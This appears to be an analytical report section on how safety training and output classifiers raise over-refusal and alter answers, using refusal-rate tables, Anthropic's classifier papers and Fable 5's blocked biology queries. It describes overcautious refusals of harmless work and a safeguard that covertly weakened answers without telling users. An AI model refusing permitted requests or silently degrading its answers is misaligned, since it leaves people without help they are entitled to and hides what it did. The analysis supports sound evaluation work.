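| Refused: ordinary user requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but in this experiment all the refusal rates ended above it. They also counted refusals by keyword, so their counts leave out indirect refusals. The training seems to have been harsher than a company would use for a released model, since it led to refusals of nearly every school mathematics problem, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to commercial models. The direction of the effects fits the Multiverse Computing team's finding that a KL penalty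 protected mainly the kinds of harmless prompt it covered.

### Classifiers around an unchanged model

An output classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so if it passes two harmless answers to a prompt, they keep their original relative probabilities, as they would under the filter target. The classifier affects harmless prompts through the answers it stops and what the user gets instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes three outcomes: the system blocks the request before any output, cuts the answer off partway, or switches to another model.

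In the village sports club example, suppose a classifier wrongly flags every mention of a wine tasting. The last two columns show what users would see if the system replaced each flagged answer with a refusal, or with an answer from a second model that always suggests a raffle.

| Answer | Model alone | Replaced by a refusal | Replaced by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 30% | 30% | 55% |
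| Wine tasting | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Quiz night | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sponsored walk | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Bake sale | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | 1% | 26% | 1% |

When the system refuses, the other four ideas keep their relative proportions, and the damage shows up in the over-refusal rate. When it falls back to the second model, raffles go from 1.5 to 2.75 times as common as quiz nights, but the refusal rate doesn't change. A developer that uses a fallback model therefore has to count fallbacks as well as refusals.

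Cutting an answer off has a different effect, because the user keeps whatever has already appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier at Anthropic that scores the answer after every token and stops it once a score crosses a threshold. This can leave the user with half an answer that the model itself would hardly ever have given. Because a single high score is enough to stop an answer, long answers have more chances of being stopped, and the answers that get through are probably shorter on average than the model's own.

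### How Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that prioritized robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the improved system, they trained two classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, one reading the user's input and one the model's output. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

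The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai. That is 19 more refused conversations, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.2 points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a lower figure for the successor, which flagged 0.05% of queries when Anthropic ran it in "shadow" on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A system in shadow normally scores live requests without acting on them. In the successor, a small probe reads the guarded model's activations during every answer and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier for a joint decision.

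Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, which exaggerates the improvement because the earlier figure is a rise in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the new one is a share of queries. In their comparison of four systems on production traffic, a version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%). The final system improves more clearly in compute use and resistance to attack.

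The 0.05% includes requests that the classifier was right to flag, so it is an upper limit on the share of all queries that were harmless and flagged. That limit is low enough to reassure most users.

### What a low average can hide

Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 10,000 are harmless questions about toxicology, and its classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 requests, all of them about toxicology. The developer can truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate for the toxicology questions is 10%. A toxicologist who sends 20 such questions in a day has an 88% chance of being blocked at least once, if each block is independent of the others. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated pipeline, one refusal can stop the whole job.

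A sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only about 50 from such a field, too few to measure its refusal rate precisely, so evaluators have to test the field separately. Sharma and colleagues did this with harmless chemistry questions from WildChat, MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). They report that the rise in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry than on ordinary traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two larger classifiers to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

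Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had far broader classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. The blocked queries included a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that these policies lowered its accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions from 93.2% to 55.6%. The lower score describes the combined system, which is what the public could use.

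An update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but this relative figure doesn't show how often a biologist's harmless questions are still diverted. If the system had been diverting 80% of harmless biology questions, an 85% reduction would leave 12% diverted, and if it had been diverting 20%, 3% would remain. The fallbacks also include requests that Anthropic still means to divert, such as those on virology and toxicology.

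A developer can also lower the false-positive rate by changing what it forbids. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that false positives in cybersecurity fell by 60%, partly because the new model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Users get more help, but the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Changed answers that no refusal rate records

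Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that weakened answers instead of refusing requests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that when the system detected requests about building frontier AI models, it deliberately made its answers less effective without telling the user. A harmless request flagged by mistake would have received a worse answer, but a count of refusals would have missed it. The system card disclosed the safeguard and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

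Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest protein requests. A yes/no count of refusals can't distinguish these hedged answers from full ones. A low over-refusal rate also doesn't show whether the answers to harmless prompts have changed or become less varied.

No developer appears to publish a KL divergence or a per-prompt diversity score for a safety intervention on a deployed model. The main text of Anthropic's two classifier papers includes neither, though system cards can run to more than 300 pages and one may contain such a figure. Measuring a classifier's effect would take little compute. The developer could sample 16 answers to each of several hundred harmless prompts in every sensitive field, run the classifier on them, and report how many answers pass and how many different ideas those answers contain. If a fallback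 model replaces the flagged answers, the count of ideas should include those in its answers.
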